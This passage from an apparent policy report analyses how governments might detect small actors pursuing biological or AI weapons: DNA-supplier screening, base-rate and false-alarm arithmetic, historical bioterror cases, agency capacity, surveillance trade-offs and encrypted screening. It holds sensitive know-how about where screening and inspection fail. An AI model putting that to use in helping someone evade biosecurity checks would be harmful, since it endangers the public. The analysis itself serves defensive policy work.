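Sentinel Bio wants governments and companies to keep secret which suppliers do not screen. This would keep $k$ low, so that even a determined buyer would have to choose a supplier more or less at random. Some buyers may not order at all if they cannot tell whether an order will lead to an investigation.

IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced the device, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. The comparison illustrates deterrence well, but it exaggerates what low coverage can do. If 2% of cars carry a transmitter, a professional thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that has it. Someone buying DNA may need to place only a few orders, which gives screening fewer chances to catch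 them. Sentinel Bio's much higher coverage target reflects this difference.

The unpublished tests of suppliers are kept secret partly to preserve this ambiguity and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. This secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone to account, because outsiders cannot check how bad the results were or whether suppliers have improved since. As a reasonable compromise, NIST could publish the industry's overall results each year and name failing suppliers only to the authorities and the suppliers themselves.

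NSTM-6 makes it harder to conceal which DNA suppliers screen orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that the US health department and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers. Researchers with federal grants need such a list to know where they may buy. But Sentinel Bio had warned in June against publicly listing suppliers that screen, because this also gives away information about those left off. The harm is limited as long as some unlisted suppliers also screen, because buyers then can't tell from the list alone whether an unlisted supplier does.

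A law covering every supplier would largely remove this conflict within the United States. Researchers could buy from any legal American supplier without consulting a list, and a dangerous buyer would have to assume that any American supplier might screen, even if some broke the law. The buyer's uncertainty about foreign suppliers would still depend on voluntary screening and other governments' rules.

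## How accurate must detection be when dangerous projects are rare?

DNA suppliers, cloud companies, AI providers and customs officers who screen for dangerous projects will all flag some honest people. If nearly everyone they check is harmless, false alarms can outnumber real finds a thousand to one, even when the check is very accurate.

### Ten dangerous projects among a million

Suppose a regulator monitors one million projects, ten of which are dangerous. The base rate, or the share of monitored projects that are dangerous, is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that an automated check flags 99% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These error rates are optimistic, since the telemetry classifier described earlier wrongly flagged about 3% of computing jobs, and it only had to recognise training, which is much easier to define than danger.

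The check finds nearly all ten dangerous projects, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged project in 1,000 is dangerous. If each flag takes ten hours to investigate and an investigator works 1,700 hours a year, reviewing them all takes about 59 staff-years. Each investigator would close 170 cases a year and see a dangerous project about once every six years, and could easily dismiss it as another false alarm.

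In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of dangerous projects that the check detects and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference here. Lowering the false alarm rate $f$ helps much more, but for one flag in ten to be real, it would have to drop from 1% to about 0.009%, or nine false alarms for every 100,000 harmless projects.

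The base rate, or the share of projects that are dangerous, matters just as much. With the original check, about 9% of flagged projects would be dangerous if the base rate were one in 1,000, and half if it were one in 100. AI providers can therefore detect fraud and hacking, which are fairly common, more easily than plots to build a weapon.

Recorded biological attacks are very rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 review that counted 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each a year. Many of these were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. These figures cover only incidents, and nobody knows how many dangerous projects never led to one, so the true base rate could be much higher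 or lower than the one in the example.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the regulator runs a second automated check on the flagged projects. It detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's. About 109 projects remain flagged, and about 9% of them are dangerous. One person could investigate them all in about eight months.

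The two checks together catch 94% of the dangerous projects instead of 99%. The loss is small here but grows quickly with weaker checks: three independent checks that each detect 80% would together catch only 51%. The second check also has to be quick, because the regulator must run it on all 10,000 flagged projects, and it would save no time if it took an investigator ten hours.

In practice, checks are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same features. A start-up that worries a DNA supplier because it has no track record may worry a bank and a cloud company for the same reason. Suppose the second check wrongly flags 20% of the harmless projects that the first one flagged, instead of 1%. About 2,000 flags would remain, and fewer than one in 200 would point to a dangerous project. Investigating them all would take nearly 12 staff-years.

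Regulators can reduce this problem by combining checks that use different information. A DNA sequence and a buyer's criminal record probably overlap less than two databases of registered companies do. But even different checks can share a weakness if they rely on the same list of known threats.

A regulator could instead investigate every project that either check flags. If the checks are independent, this would catch almost all dangerous projects but roughly double the false alarms, to about 20,000. If a careful person escapes both checks for the same reason, the second check adds work but detects few additional projects.

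### Monitoring fewer projects

Monitoring fewer projects is usually more effective. Suppose the regulator looks only at 10,000 projects that have bought a particular sensitive material, and that eight of the ten dangerous projects are among them. The base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, and the original check flags only 108 projects.

| What the regulator does | Dangerous projects caught, out of 10 | Flags to investigate | Share of flags that are real | Staff-years |
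|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on a million projects | 9.9 | 10,010 | 0.1% | 59 |
| The same, with perfect detection | 10 | 10,010 | 0.1% | 59 |
| The same, with half the false alarm rate | 9.9 | 5,010 | 0.2% | 29 |
| Two checks with related errors | 9.4 | 2,009 | 0.5% | 12 |
| Two independent checks | 9.4 | 109 | 9% | 0.6 |
| One check on 10,000 selected projects | 7.9 | 108 | 7% | 0.6 |
| Two independent checks on 10,000 selected projects | 7.5 | 9 | 88% | 0.05 |

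Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold would reduce the workload as much as monitoring a hundredth of the projects. But making a good test a hundred times better is hard, whereas monitoring a chokepoint such as DNA synthesis automatically excludes most people, because they never order synthetic DNA.

Narrowing the group the regulator watches leaves out two dangerous projects in the example, and no improvement to the check will find them. If only two of the ten dangerous projects had bought the material, the regulator would get almost as many flags and catch two projects at best. Narrowing also helps only if the selection criterion is related to danger. A random sample of 10,000 projects would, on average, have the same base rate as the full million and would probably contain no dangerous project.

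A tip can narrow the search much further, because someone who knows the person involved has picked out one project. But tips also bring false alarms. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) collected twentieth-century cases in which criminals, terrorists or government agents used biological agents, threatened to use them or took an interest in them. Of the 180 cases he could confirm in the 2001 revision, 137 were threats or hoaxes, and only 33 involved someone who had obtained an agent.

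### How small biological plots came to light

The Rajneeshee case shows how low base rates can also mislead competent investigators. In September 1984, followers of the spiritual leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in The Dalles, Oregon, to keep voters away from a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that local doctors identified salmonella within four days of the first cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then helped the state investigate. The contamination made 751 people ill, and investigators traced most of the infections to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants.

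In November the investigators concluded that poor food handling by restaurant staff had caused the outbreak. This poorly explained why the same strain had appeared in different foods at many restaurants, and why guests at private banquets in those restaurants had not fallen ill. But careless food handling often causes outbreaks, and deliberate contamination on this scale was almost unheard of, so the investigators reasonably preferred the ordinary explanation.

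Congressman James Weaver publicly accused the group in February 1985, and critics called him paranoid. The commune collapsed within a year. During the criminal investigations that followed, members confessed and investigators found a vial of the same strain in the group's laboratory.

Customer screening probably would not have stopped the group from buying the bacteria. The group bought them legally through its own medical company, which ran two clinics, a pharmacy and a laboratory.

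Some later cases involved one person and far fewer victims. In 1996 Diane Thompson, a technician at a Dallas hospital, infected 12 colleagues with bacteria that cause dysentery. According to Carus, the inquiry found that when her boyfriend was in the same hospital with similar symptoms a year before, she had falsified his laboratory tests so that his doctors would not find the infection. He suspected her at the time, but the hospital's police learned of his case only during the inquiry.

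The table adds the 2001 anthrax letters and several cases involving ricin, a plant toxin. It is a sample of well-known cases, mostly American, and a different sample would give somewhat different totals.

| Case | How it came to light | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, salmonella, 1984 | Members confessed about a year later | After |
| Thomas Lavy, ricin, 1993 | Canadian customs officers searched his car | Before |
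| Debora Green, ricin, 1995 | Her husband fell ill | After |
| Diane Thompson, dysentery bacteria, 1995–96 | Her colleagues fell ill | After |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Doctors in Florida diagnosed a victim | After |
| Roger Bergendorff, ricin, 2008 | He fell ill, and a relative found the ricin in his motel room | After |
| James Dutschke, ricin letters, 2013 | Staff screened mail to the president and a senator | Before |
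| Cologne plot, ricin, 2018 | A foreign intelligence service reportedly tipped off the German authorities | Before |
| Pascale Ferrier, ricin letters, 2020 | Staff screened mail to the White House | Before |

Five of the nine cases were discovered after someone had fallen ill. Three of these were discovered because of the victims' illnesses, one because members confessed, and one by accident. The other four were discovered before anyone was hurt, one after a tip and three through routine checks.

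Two of those three routine checks worked only after Dutschke and Ferrier had obtained the toxin and mailed it. The staff who caught the letters were screening mail for particular people, a protection that private citizens don't have. One of Dutschke's letters reached a judge in Mississippi, who was unharmed. In the third case, customs officers found Lavy's ricin in 1993, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1995. He killed himself in custody, and according to Carus, investigators never established what he wanted the ricin for.

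No licensing agency or supplier raised the alarm in any of the nine cases. The closest was Cologne, where the foreign service had reportedly noticed suspicious online purchases. A supplier did report Larry Wayne Harris, a man with links to white supremacist groups who bought plague bacteria by post in 1995. Harris said he was researching medical treatments, and Carus reports that the police found no evidence of a worse purpose. The supplier was surely right to report him, but the case shows that even an apparently strong warning can leave investigators unsure whether they have found a dangerous project.

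The unlicensed laboratories in Reedley and Las Vegas fit the same pattern, as officials learned of them by accident or from a tip.

### Luck at the border

Jay Atanda argued in a November 2026 Lawfare article that the US record of intercepting biological material is "defined more by luck than by design". His examples include the unlicensed laboratories and researchers who carried samples through airports without permission. He thinks border agencies treat biological shipments as ordinary customs items when they should actively screen them for security risks.

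Luck would play a large part in detection. Suppose officers open 2% of shipments and recognise dangerous material half the time. They would catch 1% of dangerous shipments, so somebody would have to send about 69 of them before the chance of at least one discovery reached 50%. A presentation by Lapitan on US border inspection emphasises how little time officers have for each inspection and lists the growing volume of trade and travel among the main challenges.

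Opening more parcels would also produce more false alarms. Sean Smith, who works on biological threats at US Customs and Border Protection, said that "more and more" biological material was arriving in breach of import rules, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *US border protection warns pharma of risks with incorrect biologic importation*. Many of these shipments were research materials. Atanda counts researchers who skip the paperwork to save time as a risk, and officers may well catch them more often than anyone else. Breaking an import rule is therefore only weak evidence of a dangerous project.

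In the best-known recent example, federal prosecutors announced charges in June 2025 against two Chinese nationals over samples of a crop fungus. Bari and MacIntyre (2025), in *Smuggling biological materials and illegal laboratories*, note that the two had allegedly brought the fungus through Detroit's airport for work at the University of Michigan. If that account is right, officers enforced a reasonable rule, but the case is little evidence of whether they would notice someone planning an attack.

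Inspectors can fail even when they expect smuggling. In July 1997 New Zealand's government refused farmers permission to import a virus that kills rabbits. According to Carus, officials thought someone might bring it in anyway and prepared for this. On 26 August the agriculture ministry confirmed the virus was already in the country, and some farmers later admitted they had spent weeks helping it spread. Police roadblocks failed to contain the disease, and by late 1997 the authorities still had not identified the smuggler. The government legalised the virus for rabbit control in February 1998.

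Atanda is probably right that chance plays too large a role, although a few chance discoveries cannot show how much material gets through. The most useful change would be to choose parcels for inspection using outside information, such as a supplier's report or a missing import permit, so that more of the parcels officers open contain smuggled material. A Senate bill listed by the American Institute of Physics, the *Biosecurity Smuggling Deterrence Act of 2026* (2026), would set mandatory minimum sentences for conspiring to smuggle biological agents. Longer sentences could deter some people, but they would not help officers recognise biological material in an unlabelled tube.

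### The cases nobody recorded

The detection rate is the number of dangerous projects detected divided by the number that existed. The published record gives only the first number, so it isn't enough to calculate the rate. The authorities eventually learned of all nine cases in the table, which would be a rate of 100% if there were no others, but only 10% if another 81 went unnoticed.

Carus considered it virtually certain that his list left out some real cases, and saw no way to estimate how many. Several cases on the list had surfaced only long after the event. For example, the police learned of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks from former members' confessions, and a Japanese military attempt to infect a League of Nations commission in 1932 became public only in 1994. Carus also searched mostly English-language sources, so American cases are probably over-represented.

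The missing cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones. A project that makes people ill draws the attention of doctors and police, while one that fails without hurting anyone may leave no trace. The known cases therefore overstate the share of all projects that are discovered after harm. Poisonings that doctors mistake for natural illness are also missing, as Thompson's first one would have been if she had stopped there. Intelligence services may also have stopped plots in secret, in which case the record understates how well monitoring works. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

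The record is more informative about very large attacks, since hundreds of deaths would be hard to overlook even if investigators first blamed a natural outbreak. No small actor appears to have killed that many people with a pathogen or toxin in the past 50 years. As a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in $n$ years has a yearly probability below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Here that gives an upper limit of 6%. But the rule assumes that the risk stays constant, and cheaper tools and better AI models are reasons to think it is rising. Even a 2% yearly risk would mean an 18% chance of at least one such attack in a decade.

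To measure a detection rate directly, regulators would need to know how many projects there are to find. They could have trusted testers set up harmless mock projects, much as researchers have placed test orders with DNA suppliers. If inspectors found 20 out of 100, the detection rate for projects of that kind would be about 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 13% to 29%. The testers would have to behave like real small actors, without inside knowledge of the checks. The test should also include some ordinary start-ups and hobby projects, because the share that inspectors wrongly flag would give the false alarm rate.

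## What would monitoring small actors cost in staff, money and privacy?

Regulators need staff, money and legal powers to find more of the dangerous projects, or even to measure how many they miss. The agencies closest to this work are small, and most already struggle to monitor large companies.

### The agencies that would do the work

The EU's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. An expansion that summer brought the total to about 165, according to the news site Forkast. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the Act's higher compute threshold by mid-2025,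 so the office has roughly one safety specialist per model. That may be enough for the largest developers, but it leaves few people for anyone else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who test models but have no power to regulate them. Its US counterpart, the recently renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a loan raises this year's funding to about $15 million,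 and that neither AI companies nor other parts of the government have to follow the center's advice.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for another $16 million and 34 posts for the center, which would let it publish eight evaluations of leading models in 2027 instead of four. Analysts expect about 30 models above $10^{26}$ operations by then, so even eight evaluations would cover only about a quarter of them. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give the center $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Hiring is also a problem, because most of the new research posts would pay between $144,000 and $169,000, and the same experts can earn much more at an AI company.

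The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, is larger but also overstretched. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and more leads than it could handle. It had 25 officials stationed abroad, or about one for every eight countries. He asked for 669 positions and $301 million, and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was arguing for his own budget, and Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, which makes such claims hard to check. Whatever its size, the unit looks for companies that divert servers abroad, and someone who buys seven chips and uses them in the United States has not exported anything.

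In biology, the new DNA screening policy gives NIST the job of testing screening services and suppliers. NIST's whole biotechnology programme has 150 positions and $57 million, and the 2027 budget request would cut that funding to $38 million. The White House wrote the request before it issued the screening policy, so the request may change. About 50 American companies sell gene-length DNA, a manageable number to test, but NIST would also have to test the screening services and the benchtop machines.

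| Body | Capacity | What it has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 165 staff | All general-purpose models on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, $80–90 million a year | Leading models, by agreement with developers |
| US center for AI testing | $10–15 million a year | Leading American and foreign models |
| US export enforcement | 299 positions, $122 million a year | Controlled exports to every country |
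| NIST biotechnology programme | 150 positions, $57 million a year | About 50 US DNA suppliers, besides its other work |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Roughly 75 renewal inspections a year | About 230 registered organisations |

The last two rows are the most encouraging, because a small agency can monitor a few hundred known organisations. But all six bodies monitor companies and institutions whose names they already have.

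### What banks' reports produce

Banks have checked customers and reported suspicious ones for decades, on a far larger scale than anyone proposes for DNA or computing power. In the United States, they report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and nearly 21 million routine reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year.

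The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. They employed more than 14,000 people on controls against money laundering and spent about $2.4 billion. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports.

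If that rate applied to all the reports, the 19 banks got about 25,600 follow-ups, or one for every 625 alerts. The spending comes to about $94,000 per follow-up, but that figure overstates the cost of reporting because the money also paid for identity checks and other controls. The banks also have an interest in making the system look wasteful.

The 4% figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority found that in almost 84% of the cases it recommended for prosecution, banks or other businesses had already filed some kind of report on the main suspect. Europol, the EU's police agency, concluded in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that about 10% of European reports led to further investigation. So the reports seem more useful for building a case against a known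 suspect than for finding new suspects, which is mostly what regulators need to do with small actors.

Banks also have a reason to report too much. A bank that misses a criminal can face a large penalty (TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024), while one that files a useless report loses almost nothing. DNA suppliers and AI companies would face the same incentive if the law punished only missed reports. Suppose an AI service with 800 million users reported one in 10,000 of them each year. At ten hours per report, the 80,000 reports would keep about 470 investigators busy, more than the entire US export enforcement unit employs. A law could reduce over-reporting by setting a narrow threshold and requiring the authorities to tell companies which reports were useful.

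### What happened to small drug laboratories

Controls on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines, are probably the closest precedent for using a chokepoint against small actors. Thousands of small American laboratories used these medicines to make methamphetamine. Several states restricted sales from 2004, and a federal law moved the medicines behind the pharmacy counter in 2006. Customers must now show identification and sign a log, and can buy only a limited amount.

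Police found about 24,000 laboratories and related sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. The number rose to about 15,000 in 2010 as people found ways around the limits. In a 2013 report, GAO concluded that electronic tracking of sales had helped pharmacies enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories overall. Oregon went further and required a prescription, and its count fell by more than 90%. Counts also fell sharply in other western states, so the prescription rule was probably not the only cause.

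Meanwhile, large producers in Mexico replaced the lost supply. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to other ingredients. US deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from about 2,600 in 2012 to 32,500 in 2021, although many of those deaths also involved opioids.

An earlier intervention had a similar result. In 1995, the US authorities shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price then rose from $30 to $100 a gram, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions related to the drug halved. But the price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other effects faded within 18 months.

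The restrictions mostly failed as drug policy, but they are a more encouraging precedent for biosecurity, where the aim is to stop amateurs from making something dangerous themselves. They closed many small laboratories, at least for some years. Drug users can still buy the finished product from foreign gangs, but no comparable market is known to sell finished biological weapons. The worry is that a small actor could turn to foreign DNA suppliers, much as drug producers found other ingredients.

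The controls also made it harder for people with colds to buy an effective decongestant. Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine so that they could keep their products on open shelves. In 2023 a panel of advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted unanimously that oral phenylephrine does not work as a decongestant.

### Three levels of monitoring

Governments could monitor small actors at three levels. The first requires suppliers of DNA, pathogens, hosted AI models and computing power to check their customers and report suspicious ones. The second adds a register of laboratories and large chip clusters, with inspections. The third is surveillance of the whole population, including people who buy or own nothing unusual.

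Supplier checks are cheap for the government because companies do most of the work. The government's main cost is reviewing their reports. If suppliers flagged 10,000 harmless projects a year, as in the earlier example, reviewing them would take 59 staff-years. At $200,000 per staff-year, including offices and equipment, that is about $12 million.

Registration requires many more inspectors. With a licensing system on Canada's scale, the United States would have nearly 9,000 licensed organisations. Inspecting each one every three years would mean about 3,000 inspections a year. If a typical inspection took three people five working days, including travel and the report, this would require about 210 inspectors and cost $42 million a year. At the same rate, the select agent programme's 75 renewal inspections need only five or six people, though its high-security laboratories probably take longer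 to inspect. These estimates exclude the cost of searching for laboratories that never registered.

| Level | Rough yearly cost to the US government | Legal powers needed | Who would still be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | $12 million | Duties to screen, report and keep records | People who buy nothing from a covered supplier |
| Registration with inspection | Another $42 million | Licences and power to enter premises | People who never register |
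| General surveillance | $48 billion | Power to record everyone, everywhere | People whose work looks harmless |

The first two estimates are rough, and the real costs could easily be several times higher. Even so, the first two levels together would cost much less than the export enforcement unit is asking for. The third level would cost about 900 times as much as the first two combined. That figure comes from the best-known argument for surveillance on that scale.

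### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't reliably un-invent a technology.

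Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Making a bomb takes scarce uranium or plutonium, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists did the work. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one in a kitchen from common materials, cities could not have survived for long. Among billions of people, a few would want to cause mass destruction even if they died doing it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

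The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

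Bostrom also considers dangers from powerful states and from the combined effect of many people's ordinary choices, but only the easy bomb scenario concerns small actors. To survive it, states would need to stop nearly every attempt. If 1,000 people a year tried, a system that stopped 99% of them would still let ten through. Keeping the yearly chance of even one success below 1% would mean stopping about 99.999%. Ordinary policing stops a far smaller share because it relies heavily on punishing people afterwards.

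Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would review whatever it flagged. Software could also blur intimate images. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, Bostrom writes, a government could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output. At that price, monitoring 340 million Americans would cost about $48 billion a year. He thinks such a system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

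Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true. He accepts that strong surveillance could help a despotic government stay in power, and he treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but a reason that others could outweigh.

### Objections to watching everyone

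The most obvious danger is abuse of power. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for 16 million people, and used them largely to suppress dissent. At that ratio the United States would need almost two million. Automation makes surveillance cheaper by reducing the staff it needs, but this also removes a practical limit on it. Democracies have abused much weaker powers. In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that the FBI had spied on Martin Luther King and tried to discredit him. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a lasting global dictatorship would itself be a catastrophe, and that people who propose strong world government to prevent other disasters tend to overlook this.

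Bostrom replies that going without surveillance would be worse if someone invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. This argument holds if the danger is real and surveillance prevents it. Governments would have to build the system before they could be sure of either, and they might be unable to dismantle it if they were wrong.

Errors are another problem. If the software wrongly flagged each American only once in a hundred years, officers would still get more than 9,000 false alarms a day. A false alarm can badly harm the person involved. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called an ambulance after his wife died in her sleep. The emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment that he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria in his house were harmless. Prosecutors instead charged him with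 fraud over how he had obtained $256 worth of bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008, almost four years after his wife's death.

It's also unclear how well cameras would reveal dangerous work. A recording of someone moving clear liquid between two tubes doesn't show what is in the liquid. Someone fine-tuning an AI model looks like anyone else at a computer. The officers would need the same information about materials, data and purpose that supplier checks are meant to collect.

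Other critics doubt the premise. No known technology lets an untrained person destroy a city from home, and Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons shows how hard such projects have been even for a rich group. Defences such as vaccines may also improve as fast as the threats. Bostrom could answer that past luck is weak evidence about future technologies, since if one had already destroyed civilization, nobody might be left to discuss it. That's a fair point, but it supports watching for such technologies, and perhaps planning how to respond, much more than it supports permanent surveillance of everyone today. The surveillance would also have to cover almost every country, or a small actor could work in one that had refused to take part.

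The case for general surveillance is weak on current evidence. Supplier checks and registration have the large advantage that a government can repeal them if they don't work.

### What the law allows

American law generally gives records held by a company less protection than a person's home. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, does not protect a customer's records at a bank. This makes it easier for Congress to require DNA suppliers and cloud companies to keep and report sales records. The court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history because it reveals so much about a person's life. A year of someone's conversations with a chatbot seems closer to a location history than to a list of cheques,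 so a law that gave the police open access to them would be hard to defend under the Fourth Amendment.

If the government forces a company to search its customers' messages, courts may treat the company as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. The US law on child sexual abuse material avoids this by requiring online services to report any material they find but not to search for it. A reporting law for AI companies could use the same structure, since the large providers already scan conversations voluntarily.

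In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that a housing inspector needs a warrant if the occupant refuses entry. The inspector can get one without evidence against that particular home if the visit is part of a reasonable plan for the area. Some closely regulated businesses have to accept inspections without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court listed only four such industries: alcohol, guns, mining and scrapyards. A licensing law could make consent to inspection a condition of having a laboratory. But someone in a rented room who never applied for a licence has not consented, so an inspector would normally need a warrant and some reason to pick that address.

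European courts have been stricter about keeping records on everyone. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store data about all their customers' communications for between six months and two years. In a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the court allowed general retention only for a limited time, and only when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, governments can require companies to keep most such data only if they target the requirement, for example at certain people or places.

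A 2022 ruling on airline passenger records is even closer to the problem of small actors. EU countries compare these records with databases and risk criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The court let this continue under tighter rules, including a six-month limit on keeping the records of passengers who show no sign of risk. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated check to be false matches.

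These rulings suggest that records of DNA orders would be much easier to defend in Europe than a log of everyone's chatbot use. DNA buyers are a small group, the purchase is closely connected to the danger, and most orders reveal little about the buyer's private life. The storage period could still be a problem. Under the new American policy, suppliers keep records for at least eight years, compared with five for US banks, and European lawmakers would have to justify a period that long.

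### Checks that reveal less

Technology can resolve some of the conflict between monitoring and privacy. A company developing a drug does not want outsiders to read its DNA sequences, and biosecurity experts don't want to hand out a list of the most dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, the free screening tool, uses cryptography to check the company's sequences against the list without showing either side the other's data.

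The supplier's software first cuts the order into overlapping fragments. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 fragments of 30 letters. For each fragment $s$, the software calculates a scrambled value $H(s)$ and raises it to a random power $r$, which hides it. It sends the result to servers that together hold a secret key $k$. They apply the key and send back

$$\left(H(s)^{r}\right)^{k} = H(s)^{rk}$$

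The software then removes $r$, which leaves $H(s)^k$. The database holds the dangerous fragments in the same form, so identical fragments produce identical values and everything else looks random. The servers never receive the fragment itself, and the supplier never receives the key or a readable list of dangerous fragments. Several servers each hold part of the key, so someone who breaks into one of them can't use the key.

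The screening service still learns which supplier is asking, when, and roughly how long the order is. If there is a match, someone still has to look at the sequence and the customer. The supplier knows the whole sequence because it has to make the DNA, so the privacy gain is largest for benchtop machines, where nobody outside the laboratory would otherwise see the order.

A similar method would let two suppliers find out whether both have refused the same customer. Each supplier scrambles its list of refused customers with its own key, and the two exchange lists. Each then scrambles the other's list with its own key. A customer on both lists ends up with the same value because the order of the keys doesn't matter. The suppliers learn which customers they have in common and how long each other's lists are, but not any other names on them. This could support the proposed clearinghouse for suspicious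 orders, although a misspelt name could hide a match.

Monitoring computing jobs can follow the same principle, since telemetry shows that a customer is training a model but not what data they are using. Customers could also carry a digital credential that proves they work at a licensed laboratory without giving their name. But if the supplier can't tell whether two purchases came from the same person, it can't notice a suspicious pattern across them. A compromise would be to hide the name until an order is flagged and then let a court or an independent body reveal it.

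An encrypted search is no more accurate than an open one that uses the same rules, and it wrongly flags as many harmless orders. But people whose orders aren't flagged give up much less privacy.

### What honest users pay

Rules on dangerous pathogens have already made research more expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2010) studied American research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the security laws of 2001 and 2002. The number of papers did not fall, but the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. The laws may not explain all of the increase, because research funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and the extra money may have produced fewer papers per dollar even without the laws. Even if the laws caused only part of the increase, extending similar rules to thousands more laboratories would be expensive.

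The new DNA policy puts much of its burden on universities. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, who broadly supports the policy, expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. A large university can spread that work over hundreds of research groups, but a small college may have a single officer with other duties.

Fixed costs also favour large suppliers. If complying with the rules took one employee at $120,000 a year, that would be 12% of revenue for a DNA company with $1 million in sales and 0.12% for one with $100 million. Banks show a similar but smaller difference. GAO studied 11 banks and found that anti-money-laundering controls took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the largest. If the rules drive small suppliers out of business, the remaining ones will be easier to monitor but may charge more.

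Small customers could lose the most. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money transfer firms because checking them cost more than the accounts earned, and a DNA supplier could refuse a two-person start-up or a little-known foreign institute for the same reason. A refusal could end the start-up's project. A right to a written reason and a quick appeal would help refused customers.

Governments could also pay for a shared verification service, so that researchers would prove their identity and employer once a year instead of separately to each supplier. IFP cites a cost of $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer. At that rate, checking 100,000 researchers would cost about $1.4 million a year.

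## What reduces the danger from actors nobody detects?

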